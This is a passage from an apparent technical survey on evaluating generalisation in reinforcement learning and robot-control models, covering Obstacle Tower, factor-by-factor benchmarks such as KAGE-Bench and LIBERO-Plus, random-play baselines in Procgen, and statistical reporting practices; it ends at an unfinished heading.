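Pleines and colleagues, who came seventh in the contest without using human demonstrations, later tested their agent on new styles. They trained it on 100 towers in the Ancient, Industrial and Modern styles, then tested it on five new towers in all five styles. They shortened the towers to ten floors, which removed the block puzzle, and repeated the training three times.

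The agent reached floor 8.66 on average on its training towers and about floor 6 on new towers in the familiar styles. In the two unfamiliar styles, Moorish and Future, it averaged 1.15 and 0.93. New layouts lowered its average by two to three floors, and a new style lowered it by about five more. Training in three styles was evidently not enough to prepare the agent for a fourth. Because it failed in both unfamiliar styles, it is unlikely that Juliani and colleagues had simply picked an unusually difficult one.

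The highest published score on new towers appears to be 23.6 floors, which Bou and De Fabritiis (2020) reported in *PyTorchRL* for an agent trained with PPO and a reshaped reward. Bou and De Fabritiis, whose laboratory had finished second in the contest, trained the agent for about 11 days on towers 0 to 99. They tested saved versions of it on towers 1001 to 1005 throughout training and reported the best average, so the figure is somewhat inflated. However, scores stayed above Nichol's 19.4 for a sustained period, so the improvement was not a single lucky result. This again tested only weak generalisation.

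Research on the benchmark seems to have stopped soon afterwards. The official code last changed in July 2020, according to the *obstacle-tower-env* entry on Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

The tower's slowness may have discouraged researchers from using it. On the same computer, Pleines and colleagues measured 43 steps per second for the full tower and 5,375 for CoinRun. At those speeds, 20 million steps take more than five days in a single copy of the tower and about an hour in a single copy of CoinRun.

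### One demanding environment

Juliani and colleagues wanted a benchmark that tested vision, control, planning and generalisation together, which they believed no earlier benchmark had done. In Obstacle Tower, these demands make one another harder. An agent can't reuse a plan, because the layout changes, or rely on the exact look of a door, because the lighting changes. It also can't replay a list of button presses, because platforms and enemies move unpredictably. The team expected that methods that could handle all this would also help with tasks such as robot navigation.

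This is a good argument for having at least one such benchmark. A robot in an unfamiliar building needs all these abilities at once, and an agent might pass a separate test of each and still fail when it has to combine them. A suite of many simple games, such as Procgen, might not reveal that failure.

The drawback is that a low score doesn't show which ability the agent lacked. Pleines and colleagues found a clear example in a room where the player needs two precise jumps to get the key. On new towers, their agent succeeded 33 per cent of the time in the Modern style, 30 per cent in the Industrial style and never in the Ancient style, although it had trained in all three. The comparison suggests that the agent had trouble seeing, perhaps because the key is hard to make out against the Ancient style's brown surfaces. The Ancient results alone would have looked like a failure of control.

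Scoring agents by the number of floors they complete from the bottom adds to the problem, because an agent that gets stuck on one task isn't tested on the floors above it. An agent that can't push blocks scores 10 at most, even if it could complete every later floor without a block puzzle. Researchers can partly avoid this by starting agents on different floors, which even version 1.0 allows, and reporting the success rate for each floor.

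Five test towers are also very few. The contest scores are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each agent attempted five towers once each. If Unity scored the entries that way, Nichol's agent solved 97 floors in total. A single failure on floor 4 of a tower where it would otherwise have solved 20 floors would have lowered its average by 3.2, almost its entire lead over second place. The agent that Pleines and colleagues trained did have such early failures, sometimes finishing all ten floors of a tower and sometimes getting stuck on the first floor of the same one. The generator can supply any number of towers, so the only reason to use so few is the time it takes to run them.

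New styles are harder to produce because artists have to make them. There are only five, so a researcher can hold out one or two, which is too few to estimate reliably how an agent would perform in styles in general. Version 2.0 makes failures easier to trace by letting researchers set the style, lighting, layout and room contents separately. For example, they can change a tower's appearance while keeping its floor plan.

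## Changing one known factor at a time

In most benchmarks that use a level generator, a single seed determines everything about a level, so they lack the separate controls that Obstacle Tower 2.0 has.

### What a seed can't isolate

Kirk and colleagues argue that this limits what researchers can learn. To find out why an agent failed on a new Procgen level, for example, a researcher would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart. Only the number of training seeds is easy to change. The benchmark therefore measures transfer in general, and a researcher working on one weakness, such as sensitivity to lighting, can't tell whether a new method has reduced it.

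Kirk and colleagues want to keep generators, which are often the only good way to get enough variety. They propose that the researcher set the important factors directly and the generator supply the detail. Besides Obstacle Tower, they cite MiniHack, where a researcher can specify as much of a level as an experiment needs and let the generator fill in the rest.

Testers can vary only the factors they think of, which is the argument for diversity. *RoboTwin-Phys* (2026) tested five robot-control models in a simulator that already randomised appearance and layout. This randomisation lowered their success rates by only 0.1 to 6 percentage points, so the models would have seemed robust if testing had stopped there. When the physical conditions varied as well, success fell to between 32 and 44 per cent.

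But a generator would not have exposed this weakness either, unless its programmers had made the physics vary. Testers can catch a factor they forgot only if the variety comes from somewhere other than their own list, most obviously from real places. *RoboColosseum* (2026) tests eight models on four types of robot, partly on varied real-world tasks with no adaptation beforehand. Such tests need operators, equipment and coordination between sites, and the cause of a failure in an unfamiliar kitchen is as hard to trace as that of a failure on an unfamiliar seed. It makes sense to use broad tests to detect failures and controlled tests to find their causes.

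### Factors, ranges and combinations

A tester can vary at least six kinds of factor:

- appearance, such as colours, lighting and the position of the camera
- layout, meaning where objects, obstacles and the agent itself start
- dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to an action, for example through friction or weight
- the goal
- the instructions, meaning the words in which the agent receives its goal
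- other agents, such as opponents or team-mates

Benchmarks vary some of these factors more often than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, 42 varied the starting state and 29 varied what the agent observes, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. Redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. When the goal varies, the agent needs some sign of which goal applies, because otherwise no single policy could succeed at all of them.

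With two numerical factors, researchers can test a policy on new combinations of values it saw separately in training, as well as on interpolation and extrapolation (testing inside and outside the training range). In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The test can then combine low friction with low gravity, which the policy never encountered together in training.

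| Friction in the test | Gravity in the test | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | New combination of familiar values |
| 0.2 | 1 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

The test in the second row is harder than it looks because the grip that keeps a walking robot from slipping depends on friction multiplied by gravity. Both values are familiar from training, but their product never fell below 0.5 there and is 0.25 in the test.

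Some factors, such as visual style, have no order, so no value lies between two others. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, and then extrapolation along an ordered factor. They expect an entirely new value of an unordered factor, such as Obstacle Tower's withheld style, to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate at all without built-in knowledge or some way to adapt. Training on a wider range helps. Varying the factors together also helps, because the policy can then learn that they are independent.

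### KAGE-Bench: the same game drawn differently

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates visual factors in a simple platform game. The agent sees one image at a time and can move left, move right and jump. It receives reward for moving further right than it has so far in the episode, and small penalties for jumping, standing still and using up time. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers 490 units of distance, nearly as far as a perfect run.

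The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of settings. The agent trains in one setting of a pair, and the other differs from it in exactly one visual parameter. The physics and rewards are identical, so the change can affect the result only through the actions the agent chooses. For a policy without memory, this has a simple mathematical form:

probability of action *a* in state *s* = sum over images *o* of (probability that the game draws *s* as *o*) × (probability that the policy picks *a* on seeing *o*)

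Redrawing the game changes the first factor in each product but not the second. This gives the agent a new rule for acting in the same underlying game, and the generalisation gap equals the difference in return between the old rule and the new one.

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO ten times on each pair, for 25 million timesteps per run. The table shows the average results for each type of change.

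| What changes | Pairs | Success in the training setting | Success in the changed setting | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30.5% |
| Colour of the platforms | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4.0% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 20.8% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 11.7% |

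With filters on the images, the trained agents still covered almost 90 per cent of their usual distance but hardly ever finished, so measuring only distance would have missed most of the failure. They finished far less often than a policy that ignores the screen and always holds down "right" and "jump". That policy succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes, though its constant jumping gives it a very poor return.

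The averages hide large differences within each type. Adding characters drawn from 27 designs had no effect on success, but adding seven shapes identical to the agent cut it by 92 per cent. Changing a black background to one of three unfamiliar colours cut success by 99 per cent. The same three colours cut it by only 19 per cent when the agent had trained on red, green and blue backgrounds. An agent trained on three background pictures was no less successful on a fourth. Evidently, even a little variety in training can teach an agent to ignore a factor.

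The ranking of factors may not hold in general. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with PPO, to include both mild and severe failures, and they warn that the ranking may differ for other agents. There is also no common unit for comparing a reversal of hue with a new costume for the agent. For each run they recorded the best score at any point in training, which inflates the results in the changed settings because picking that point requires access to the test.

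Data augmentation with random coloured patches, as in CoinRun, improved success on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. Randomly cropping and resizing the images stopped the agent from learning the game at all, probably because it needs exact screen positions to time its jumps.

### Robot models that score above 90 per cent

In robotics, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Such models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Many researchers compare them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. The best models succeed more than 95 per cent of the time.

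*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects shifted by amounts too small to see. This is close to the old Atari practice. A high score doesn't require understanding language either. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) reports a score of 93.9 per cent for a tiny model that receives a task number instead of a sentence.

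*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, varying seven factors one at a time. The models averaged 91 per cent on the unaltered tasks.

| Factor changed | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 28% | 0% to 66% |
| Starting position of the arm | 31% | 4% to 50% |
| Image noise | 51% | 12% to 79% |
| Object layout | 61% | 32% to 77% |
| Lighting | 61% | 4% to 92% |
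| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 27% to 84% |
| Background | 68% | 15% to 93% |

Moving the camera or the arm reduced performance the most. Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues describe them as modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or swing by up to 75 degrees around the scene. The table's ranking therefore depends on the size of each change, and a smaller camera movement might have reduced performance less than a larger change of lighting.

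The second camera on the robot's wrist explains much of the models' resistance to lighting changes. With the main camera's picture black, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts, because the wrist camera kept showing the object at close range. Moving the main camera cut success to 17 per cent for a version of one model that had no wrist camera, compared with 60 per cent for the version with both cameras.

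Fei and colleagues also tested two kinds of layout change separately. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely reduced several models' performance, but moving the object they had to pick up reduced it greatly. Zhou and colleagues measured how far that object could be moved before the models failed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

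### What the instruction tests say about memorisation

Rewording the instructions had only a mild effect on the OpenVLA-OFT model because it made little use of them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions on one group of tasks, the model did about as well as it had with the correct ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

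A tester needs two types of change: those that should leave the robot's behaviour as it was, like rewording the instruction or using a new tablecloth, and those that should alter it, like naming a different object. A policy that ignores its instructions can pass every test of the first type but will fail the second.

Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour when they replaced the instruction with random letters, and when they removed the salad dressing. The robot reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the models rely on memorised action sequences and layouts.

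This is right about the layouts but a little too strong about the actions. When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras, success fell nearly to zero, so the models were not replaying a fixed recording as the Brute did on Atari. The results fit a policy that recognises a familiar scene and carries out the movement that went with it in training. The results from changing the camera angle are weaker evidence of memorisation than those from swapping objects, because a policy trained on one angle has had no chance to learn how the picture relates to the arm's movements from another.

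Results from more varied training support that distinction. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 demonstrations with altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56 to 93 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 22 to 30 per cent when the arm was moved. The new demonstrations came from the same software as the test, so the camera test had become much closer to interpolation.

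Models from 2026 do better overall, but they have different weak points, so the changes that hurt one model are a poor guide to what will hurt another. One model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 97 per cent on LIBERO and 80 per cent on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, where its lowest reported scores were for changes to the arm's starting position and the camera. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 88 per cent overall and 96 per cent with a moved arm, but only 61 per cent with a moved camera and 58 per cent with a changed layout. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) was weakest on changes to lighting and background, which had done relatively little harm to most of the earlier models.

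Problems with changed instructions have persisted longer. On LIBERO-PRO, the model in *Leap-VLA* typically reverted to the task it had trained on when given an instruction for a different one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) repeated the swapped-object test with physical robots. In its tests, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model succeeded with the newly named object in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts and with the original one in more than 90 per cent.

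### Tests on physical robots

*RoboSnap* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) changed six factors one at a time on a physical robot. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 30 demonstrations for each of ten tasks, then ran every task 30 times under each condition. They trained a second version on a mixture of 60 per cent real demonstrations and 40 per cent simulated or augmented ones.

| Condition | Real demonstrations only | Mixed demonstrations |
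|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Other objects in the background | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Lighting | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Table texture | 25.7% | 35.0% |
| Object moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Arm started elsewhere | 5.7% | 23.3% |

The factors rank in much the same order as in the simulated tests. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier benchmarks, where camera position and starting positions mattered more than lighting and background. The success rate of the robot trained only on real demonstrations fell by more than four-fifths when its arm started in a different position. Training on the mixed demonstrations reduced that loss to less than half. Scores were also low in the unchanged condition, and a policy that fails two-thirds of the time under familiar conditions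 has problems besides poor transfer.

Holding out a single factor can also reveal a difference between two methods that otherwise perform about equally. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that uses pictures of the same moment from several cameras. With the camera in positions seen in training, the two methods succeeded in 80 and 79 of 90 attempts. With the camera in new positions, the robot took headphones off a stand in 5 of 30 attempts after ordinary training and in 14 of 30 with the new method.

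### Several changes at once

A robot at work may face a knocked camera, evening light and an unfamiliar phrase on the same day. Testing each change separately doesn't show how well the robot will handle them together. Suppose a robot succeeds 95 per cent of the time under each of six changes. It would pass all six separate tests in 95 per cent of situations if its failures always occurred in the same situations, but in only 70 per cent if they never coincided. Multiplying the six rates gives 74 per cent, which is correct only if the failures are independent. None of these figures accounts for interactions between the changes.

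Sawada and Kasahara fixed 400 combinations of a LIBERO task, a starting state and six specific changes. They tested six models on each combination, applying the changes one at a time and all together, at three strengths.

At the middle strength, OpenVLA-OFT passed every separate test but failed the combined one in 13.5 per cent of situations, and failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one in another 13.75 per cent. The two groups nearly cancelled out, so the overall pass rate hardly moved although more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. For another model, VLA-JEPA, three-quarters of the failures under mild combined changes were in situations where it had passed with each change separately.

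Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since three of the six models choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara retested those three and got similar rates, but this doesn't show that the same situations failed again. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so randomness in its own choices can't explain its result.

### Choosing factors and ranges for a planned use

The choice of which factors to change should start from the place where the agent will work. Suppose a pharmacy wants a robot arm to move medicine boxes from a shelf to a tray. Before testing, its engineers could spend two weeks recording what varies there. They might find that people knock the camera by up to 4 degrees, boxes sit up to 6 centimetres from their marks and weigh between 20 and 400 grams, and staff phrase their requests in many ways. The engineers should also include things the camera can't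 show. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that an image can reveal an object's shape while leaving its weight and friction uncertain.

Next, the engineers should compare these ranges with the training data. If the arm trained on boxes of 50 to 200 grams, a test at 120 grams is interpolation, and tests at 20 and 400 grams are extrapolation the pharmacy can't avoid. A 2-kilogram box would also be extrapolation, but nobody there will ever ask for one, so a failure would be irrelevant to this use.

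Tests should cover several strengths of each factor, including one somewhat beyond the recorded range. Suppose the arm succeeds 95 per cent of the time with the camera in place, 94 per cent with it turned by 2 degrees, 60 per cent at 4 degrees and 10 per cent at 8. The pharmacy may then be better off buying a stiffer bracket than retraining the model. The average over the three turned positions, 55 per cent, would not show that success drops sharply only beyond 2 degrees. The boxes should start in the same positions in every test, so that only the camera differs.

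The engineers also need to test changes that should alter what the arm does. They can leave the shelf unchanged and ask for a different box, or for one that isn't there. If the arm still picks up the usual box, its good results with reworded requests are very weak evidence that it follows requests.

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Six factors at three strengths each make 729 combinations, or 36,450 trials at 50 trials per combination. Testing the factors one at a time takes 18 conditions. Adding the unchanged condition and three in which all the factors change together makes 22 conditions, or 1,100 trials. At a minute per trial, that takes about 18 hours, compared with about 25 days of continuous testing for every combination.

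The time saved is best spent on a supervised trial in the pharmacy, with nobody controlling the conditions. If the arm fails there in a way that the results from the 22 conditions didn't predict, the engineers have probably left out a factor, such as a shiny new type of packaging. They can check by varying that factor on its own.

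## Scoring held-out performance and reading the gap

Once an agent has played its test levels, the tester has hundreds or thousands of returns to interpret. Most researchers average them and report the generalisation gap. Both numbers are easy to misread, especially the gap.

### Why a small gap can mislead

An agent that fails on every level has a gap of zero, and so does one that plays every level perfectly. Rearranging the definition shows what is missing:

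held-out return = training return − gap

A smaller gap is progress only if the agent has improved on held-out levels, because the gap also shrinks when the agent gets worse on training levels, as happened in the moss-and-lava mazes of Garcin and colleagues.

The gap measures transfer accurately only if the two sets of levels are also equally hard. Suppose an agent scores 2 points lower on the held-out levels because their layouts are unfamiliar, but 2 points higher because they are easier. The gap is then zero, although the agent transfers imperfectly. If the held-out levels were harder, even an agent that transferred perfectly would have a gap. Large random samples from one generator usually differ little in difficulty, but levels from different sources can differ a lot. In the Boulderdash experiments of Justesen and colleagues, the maximum score was 29.80 on hard generated levels and 50.00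 on human-designed ones, so the difference between raw returns on the two sets would have meant very little.

Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the held-out return first and the gap only as an additional measure. They suggest using the gap to break ties between methods with similar held-out returns, and to inform users who care more about predictable performance than about the highest average. Someone applying an algorithm in a new setting might prefer one with a lower held-out return but a much smaller gap, because its performance in training better predicts its performance in use. That argument works only if the gap stays small in the new setting, which a benchmark can't guarantee.

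### A random floor for eight Procgen games

A held-out return is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent that had learned nothing would score. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari therefore measures a random floor, the return of an agent that picks every action at random. The random agent plays the same levels under the same test code as the trained one. Using the same code matters because details such as how it counts episodes can change a score, just as the software around a language model can change that model's score.

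Procgen's normalised return uses a published constant for each game as its zero point. Keshari instead measures the zero point on both the training and the held-out levels, which takes only minutes.

The study trained PPO on 200 easy levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million timesteps. It trained two network designs three times each, for six runs per game. Each trained network then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels.

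Keshari repeated these tests with two ways of choosing actions. A PPO policy assigns a probability to every action. In sampled testing, the agent draws its action at random from those probabilities, as it does during training. In greedy testing, it always takes the most probable action. The two methods hardly differ when one action has nearly all the probability, but many of these policies spread it widely. The table shows average returns on held-out levels.

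| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same weights scored five times the floor with sampled actions and about half the floor with greedy ones. In all six runs, the sampled score was above the floor and the greedy score was below it. A researcher who tested only with greedy actions would have concluded that training had made the agent worse.

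One plausible explanation is that a greedy agent can get stuck. If its most probable action in some position is to walk into a wall, it will keep doing so until time runs out, whereas a sampling agent will eventually try something else.

Another possible explanation is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 0.2 to each of three actions that move left, and 0.4 to moving up. Sampling from the policy would move the agent left 60% of the time, but the greedy rule always chooses up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable. None of the eight games' scores improved by a statistically significant amount, and Miner's fell slightly further, to 0.47. This makes the first explanation more likely, though Keshari did not test it directly.

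Greedy testing sometimes gives higher scores than sampling, as it did in all six FruitBot runs and five of six BossFight runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Sampling is the better default for PPO because it tests the policy that PPO trained. Anyone who intends to run the agent greedily, perhaps to make a robot's behaviour repeatable, needs the greedy score as well. For algorithms such as DQN, which estimate the value of each action, the greedy rule is the trained policy.

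### What other researchers' code does

Keshari also examined the published code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all 11 sample actions when testing agents with probabilistic policies, such as PPO's. Nine of the 11 inherit sampling from a default setting or the training code instead of setting it explicitly in the test code.

Every project used the same action-selection rule on training and held-out levels, so the audit gives no reason to think that a published gap is wrong. It does suggest that most researchers never considered how the rule affected their results. Papers should state the rule, because someone who reproduces an experiment with greedy action selection could get a very different score from the same network.

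### How far the floor results go

With sampled actions, five of the eight games had held-out scores clearly above the floor. Results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive because the two network designs scored very differently, and Heist scores were indistinguishable from random play.

The random floor is most useful for ruling out transfer, because it is easy to beat. The Dodgeball agents scored clearly above it, but their normalised return was −0.02, so they did no better than a policy trained with the screen blanked out. A simple script, like the one that beat PPO on many Sonic levels, would often be a more demanding comparison.

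The study's agents were also weak. They trained on easy levels for about a third of the usual 25 million timesteps, without the usual rescaling of rewards, and their average normalised return on held-out levels was only 0.19. Longer training often concentrates a policy's probabilities on fewer actions, which should bring sampled and greedy scores closer together. The study also covers only six runs per game, half of Procgen's games and one learning algorithm. The results for Miner are too consistent across the six runs to be chance, but they are weak evidence of how often a fully trained agent would behave the same way.

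### Heist: a large gap and no measurable transfer

Keshari trained agents for 25 million timesteps in three of the games. Heist is the clearest example of why the floor matters. The figures below are averages over 12 training runs with sampled actions.

| | Training levels | Held-out levels | Training minus held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
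| Agents minus floor | 3.40 | −0.15 | 3.55 |

Finishing a Heist level earns 10 points and failing earns nothing, so the agents' average scores of 6.94 on training levels and 3.00 on held-out levels mean that they finished about 69 per cent of the former and 30 per cent of the latter. Random play, which sets the floor, finished about 35 and 32 per cent. The agents therefore had no detectable advantage over random play on held-out levels, and the ratio of their two scores, 43 per cent, overstates how much of their performance transferred.

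The 95 per cent interval for the agents' advantage over random play on held-out levels runs from −0.73 to 0.44 points. Training may therefore have helped the agents finish up to about 4 per cent more of these levels, or it may have made them perform worse. "No measurable transfer" is the right description, because the result doesn't prove that transfer was exactly zero.

The random agent also has a gap, of 0.39 points, although it has learned nothing. The held-out levels may be slightly harder, or the difference may be due to chance, since each floor has a standard error of 0.24.

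After 8 million timesteps, the Heist agents had scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out ones, a gap of 1.54. By 25 million, the gap had more than doubled while the held-out return had barely moved. The agents had not become worse at transferring what they knew. They had become better at the 200 levels they practised on. (The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time was not the only difference.)

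Comparing gaps between the two network designs is just as misleading. At 25 million timesteps their gaps were 4.47 and 3.41, a statistically clear difference, but their held-out returns, about 2.7 and 3.3, were both close to the floor of 3.15. Keshari calls such a difference in gaps weak evidence about generalisation, which is fair. About a third of the difference came from the second network's lower score on its training levels.

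### Keeping tuning separate from the final test

Before the final test, researchers choose many settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalties. Choosing them by held-out return weakens the final test, as it did for the delivery robot whose engineers reused their test plans.

This has been common practice on Procgen. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), for example, introduced a method that revisits the training levels from which an agent can still learn the most. It tried 15 combinations of two settings for each version of the method and compared them by average test return. It drew test levels from everything the generator can make, so the settings were unlikely to overfit to particular levels. But the winning combination in such a search tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score will overstate how well it does when tested again.

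The solution is a third set of levels, used for tuning and for choosing between trained networks. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recorded play from 200 levels of each Procgen game, used 50 for tuning and selection, and kept 100 for the final test. A level generator can produce the extra levels with almost no work.

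The random seeds used to tune the training settings also need to be separate from those used to test them. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, searched automatically for good settings, then trained new agents with the best settings and fresh seeds. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, settings that one search method had tuned on a single seed had an average score of 71 on that seed and 341 on ten new ones (lower is better). In Procgen's BigFish, the settings from another method did about five times worse on new seeds.

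Tuning on more seeds did not reliably solve this. In Acrobot, random search found settings that worked better on new seeds when it used three tuning seeds instead of one, but the method that had gone from 71 to 341 did slightly worse than before. Whatever the tuning method, the reported score should come from seeds not used for tuning. Eimer and colleagues also recommend giving the new method and the baseline the same tuning budget. The PPO baseline in the 2020 Procgen competition did not get an equal budget.

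### Testing one saved network on known levels

A final score should measure one fixed checkpoint, a saved copy of the network at one moment. Six of the 12 projects that Keshari examined instead report a running average of test episodes played during training. The network changes between those episodes, so the average doesn't measure any single version that someone could load and use.

Researchers should also decide in advance which checkpoint to test. The simplest choice is the last one, but they can also use the one that scores highest on the tuning levels. Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest on the test levels inflates the result, and so does keeping the best of three trials, as the competition did.

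Using maximum scores can inflate results enough to reverse a ranking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined several algorithms on a version of the Atari benchmark that allows only two to three hours of play. The algorithm CURL had appeared to beat an older one, DER, but CURL's published results came from a protocol that used maximum scores. When they scored DER the same way, it did far better than the published CURL results. Their own comparison of 100 runs of each algorithm also strongly favoured DER.

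The choice of test levels can change a conclusion too. Unless the tester fixes the random seed, Procgen draws different levels from the held-out set each time. Keshari compared the held-out returns of the two network designs in Heist on three such selections. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the designs were equal, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference would have been significant on one selection but not on another. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, and averaging over several selections makes it depend less on which levels were drawn.

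### Why the training run is the unit to count

Testing one network for 10,000 episodes measures that network's performance precisely, but it doesn't show how well another network would perform if it were trained the same way with a different random seed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result from a single seed as "an anecdote". The strength of the evidence for a claim about a learning method therefore depends on the number of training runs.

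The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *n* is the number of independent results and *s* is their standard deviation. Suppose five training runs produce agents that finish 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of held-out levels, each measured over 1,000 episodes. The average is 60 per cent and *s* is 15.8 percentage points, so the standard error is 15.8 / √5 = 7.1 points. Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent would give √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000), or 0.7 points, which is ten times too small because each run's 1,000 episodes all come from the same network.

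If separate runs all train on the same 200 levels, the chance selection of those levels affects every run's score. Cobbe and colleagues avoided this in their CoinRun experiments by drawing new training levels for every run.

When runs vary widely, a significance test can fail to distinguish a poor method from the best one. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for simulated four-legged robots, with five runs of each. For one robot, the best method averaged 91.2 per cent success on moderately difficult terrain. A method that averaged 90.2 per cent was significantly worse, because both methods' scores varied by less than a percentage point between runs, but one that averaged 70.3 per cent was not, because its runs had a standard deviation of 26 points. With that much variation, five runs were too few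 to tell whether it was really worse. For reasons like this, Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing significance tests with intervals that show how large or small the true difference could be.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising results from many games with the interquartile mean. They pool the normalised returns of all runs in all games, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

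Take two games with four runs each:

- Game A: 0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70
- Game B: 0.00, 0.10, 0.20, 0.90

The ordinary mean of the eight scores is 0.45. The interquartile mean drops 0.00 and 0.10 from the bottom and 0.70 and 0.90 from the top:

interquartile mean = (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.475

The interquartile mean excludes the lucky run in Game B, but it also excludes the two worst failures, so it should be reported alongside each game's average (0.60 and 0.30).

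The interquartile mean is most useful on Atari, where some agents have a normalised score above 50 in a single game, which can dominate an ordinary mean. Procgen's scale normally stops at 1, so this is much less likely there. Agarwal and colleagues also compare the interquartile mean with the median, which doesn't change even if an agent scores zero in nearly half the games. On their Atari data, the median needed 50 to 100 runs to give a reliable result.

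A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary might change if somebody repeated all the training. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified version, which treats each game separately:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the new list.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
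4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of the results. The remaining range is the 95 per cent interval.

In the example, one draw might give 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70 for Game A and 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20 for Game B, for an interquartile mean of 0.35. Another might give 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70 for Game A and 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90 for Game B, for an interquartile mean of 0.625. With four runs per game, the estimate varies too much to justify reporting 0.475 to three decimal places.

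The bootstrap can't make up for having very few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that it gave good intervals with about ten runs per game, but intervals that were too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, but points out that it needs more data to give a tight interval than some older methods, such as Student's *t*. The older methods are worth using when the scores meet their assumptions. A comparison of two algorithms should report an interval for the difference between them, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

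Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published Procgen results with ten runs per game, and several claimed improvements became doubtful. They estimated the probability that a run of the newer method would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For some claims, this probability was only 50 to 70 per cent. UCB-DrAC, a method that automatically chooses how to alter the training images, had a 40 to 50 per cent probability of beating Prioritized Level Replay, despite the claim that it was better. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so it should accompany the scores, not replace them.

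### When to report the worst case

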